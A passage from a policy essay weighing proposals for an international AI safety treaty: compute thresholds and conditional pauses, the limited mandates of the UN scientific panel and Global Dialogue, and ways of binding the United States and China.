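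The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose is less drastic. National AI safety institutes set and revise a compute threshold, and public testers examine models above it during development, with access to their inner workings if necessary. If the testers find the risk unacceptable, the governments concerned must make sure that development pauses. The treaty is conditional because training may continue as long as the testers are satisfied.

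This design lets technical staff decide what counts as dangerous, and they can respond to new evidence faster than diplomats can. But the institutes could still disagree, and the proposal has no voting rule for cases where, for example, the British institute finds an American model unacceptable and the American institute does not. Institutes may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so they would have to trust one another's results. An American official would have to believe a Chinese report on a Chinese model. Ideally, the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, which would close the largest loophole but probably cost the treaty much of its support.

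Both drafts leave their most contested decisions to officials, at a new international agency in the first and at national institutes in the second. Governments might therefore argue about those officials' powers as hard as they have argued about the definition of terrorism. Leaving the decisions to officials may still be an improvement, because they would have a particular model's test results to discuss and would not have to agree in advance on every future case, as the terrorism negotiators have had to.

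### What the UN panel and dialogue can do

The UN's scientific panel on AI seems too limited in its mandate and powers to serve as a treaty's technical body. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended giving such a panel a working group to produce an agreed definition of risk and suggest thresholds, but governments did not include this in the panel's mandate. The UN General Assembly asked it only for non-prescriptive annual reports and shorter briefs, and gave it no power to inspect a company, obtain an unreleased model or change a rule.

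The panel's first findings suggest that it could not yet have supplied a threshold anyway. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, calls evaluation "critically underdeveloped". Studies show that AI lowers the expertise needed to make and use biological agents, but the panel considers the extent of the danger poorly understood. It also recommends evaluating the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, rather than the model alone. That advice is sound for judging a product but hard to apply in a treaty that regulates models before anyone deploys them.

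The panel interprets its exclusion from military matters strictly, and does not cover chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. This may matter less than it seems for setting a threshold, because a test of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen is the same whoever the user is. The exclusion would matter a good deal if governments also wanted to assess how likely states were to use that ability.

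The panel could still do preparatory work. It may form its own working groups, and it has offered in its report to take on new tasks from governments. The General Assembly could ask it for a brief on what current tests can and cannot detect, and on how much models at different levels of ability help a novice. The panel could answer without recommending a limit. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because doing so would politicise the evidence.

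Political questions belong in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The chairs found four areas of emerging agreement, summarised on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page: AI's promise for development, the divide between countries, human rights (particularly children's), and the need for cooperation. None of these addresses which AI capabilities are too dangerous. Tanner and colleagues report that in written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A negotiator who offered poorer countries only limits would evidently misjudge what their governments want.

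The dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Its chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. They could try to include a list of dangerous capabilities, but it would have no legal force. The General Assembly may decide the future of both the dialogue and the panel at a review in its 2027–28 session, which would be the natural time to give the panel a larger role. The United States would probably resist. When it opposed the panel's appointment, its delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

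### A treaty without the United States or China

A vote can produce a treaty, but it can't ensure that the treaty governs the most capable models. The UN panel reports that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, and that companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. If both countries stayed out, the treaty might bind no leading developer. In 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

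Supporters can reply that important states sometimes join late. China abstained in the vote on the Arms Trade Treaty but joined it in 2020. France and China joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. Such delays were tolerable for treaties meant to last for generations, but they would be far too long if the models that worry governments arrive within a few years.

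Another reply is that developers want foreign customers, so members could refuse models from companies that did not meet the treaty's standards. Robert Trager and co-authors have proposed certifying countries and restricting trade in AI with the uncertified, and the Montreal Protocol similarly barred trade in its listed chemicals with countries outside it. But the Protocol's members could buy what they needed from each other. The UN panel warns that most countries depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt, so a boycott might hurt them before it hurt the developers. A boycott also would not affect a model that a company kept for its own staff, or one whose weights anyone could download.

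Members might have more leverage over hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and a handful of countries control other essential inputs. The countries that control these supplies could in principle refuse to sell to anyone outside the treaty, but several of them depend on the United States for their defence. Governments that might have formed their own bloc are being drawn into two others. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Tanner and colleagues also report that 29 countries signed an agreement at a conference in Shanghai in July to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

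A treaty can also influence countries that haven't joined it by stigmatizing a weapon. After the landmine ban, the United States stopped using mines almost entirely, and for some years its policy allowed them only in Korea. In 2024, however, it sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Stigma seems to work best on weapons that an army can do without, and neither the United States nor China sees advanced AI as something it can do without. At the UN in February, the American delegate described it as one of the technologies that would decide "economic and strategic competition" in this century.

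The United States and China could instead agree with each other first. PauseAI, a campaign group, would give priority to bringing them in, and Scholefield and colleagues consider both essential to the treaty they propose. Presidents Biden and Xi set a small precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their statement was not binding and required neither country to reveal anything about its models. American policy has since become more guarded. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", and a treaty partner could make little use of a definition that is kept secret.

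Drafters could make the treaty take effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it, which would reassure each that it would not be bound alone. Governments tried this kind of condition with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. India blocked the treaty in a forum that required consensus in 1996, and the General Assembly then adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the text required ratification by 44 named countries, including India, and thirty years later it is still not in force. An AI treaty could avoid that by making only its limits on training wait for the United States and China, while duties to report incidents, protect models from theft and identify large customers applied at once to any country that joined. The test-ban treaty came to work a little like this, since its monitoring stations have been running for years and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear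 tests.
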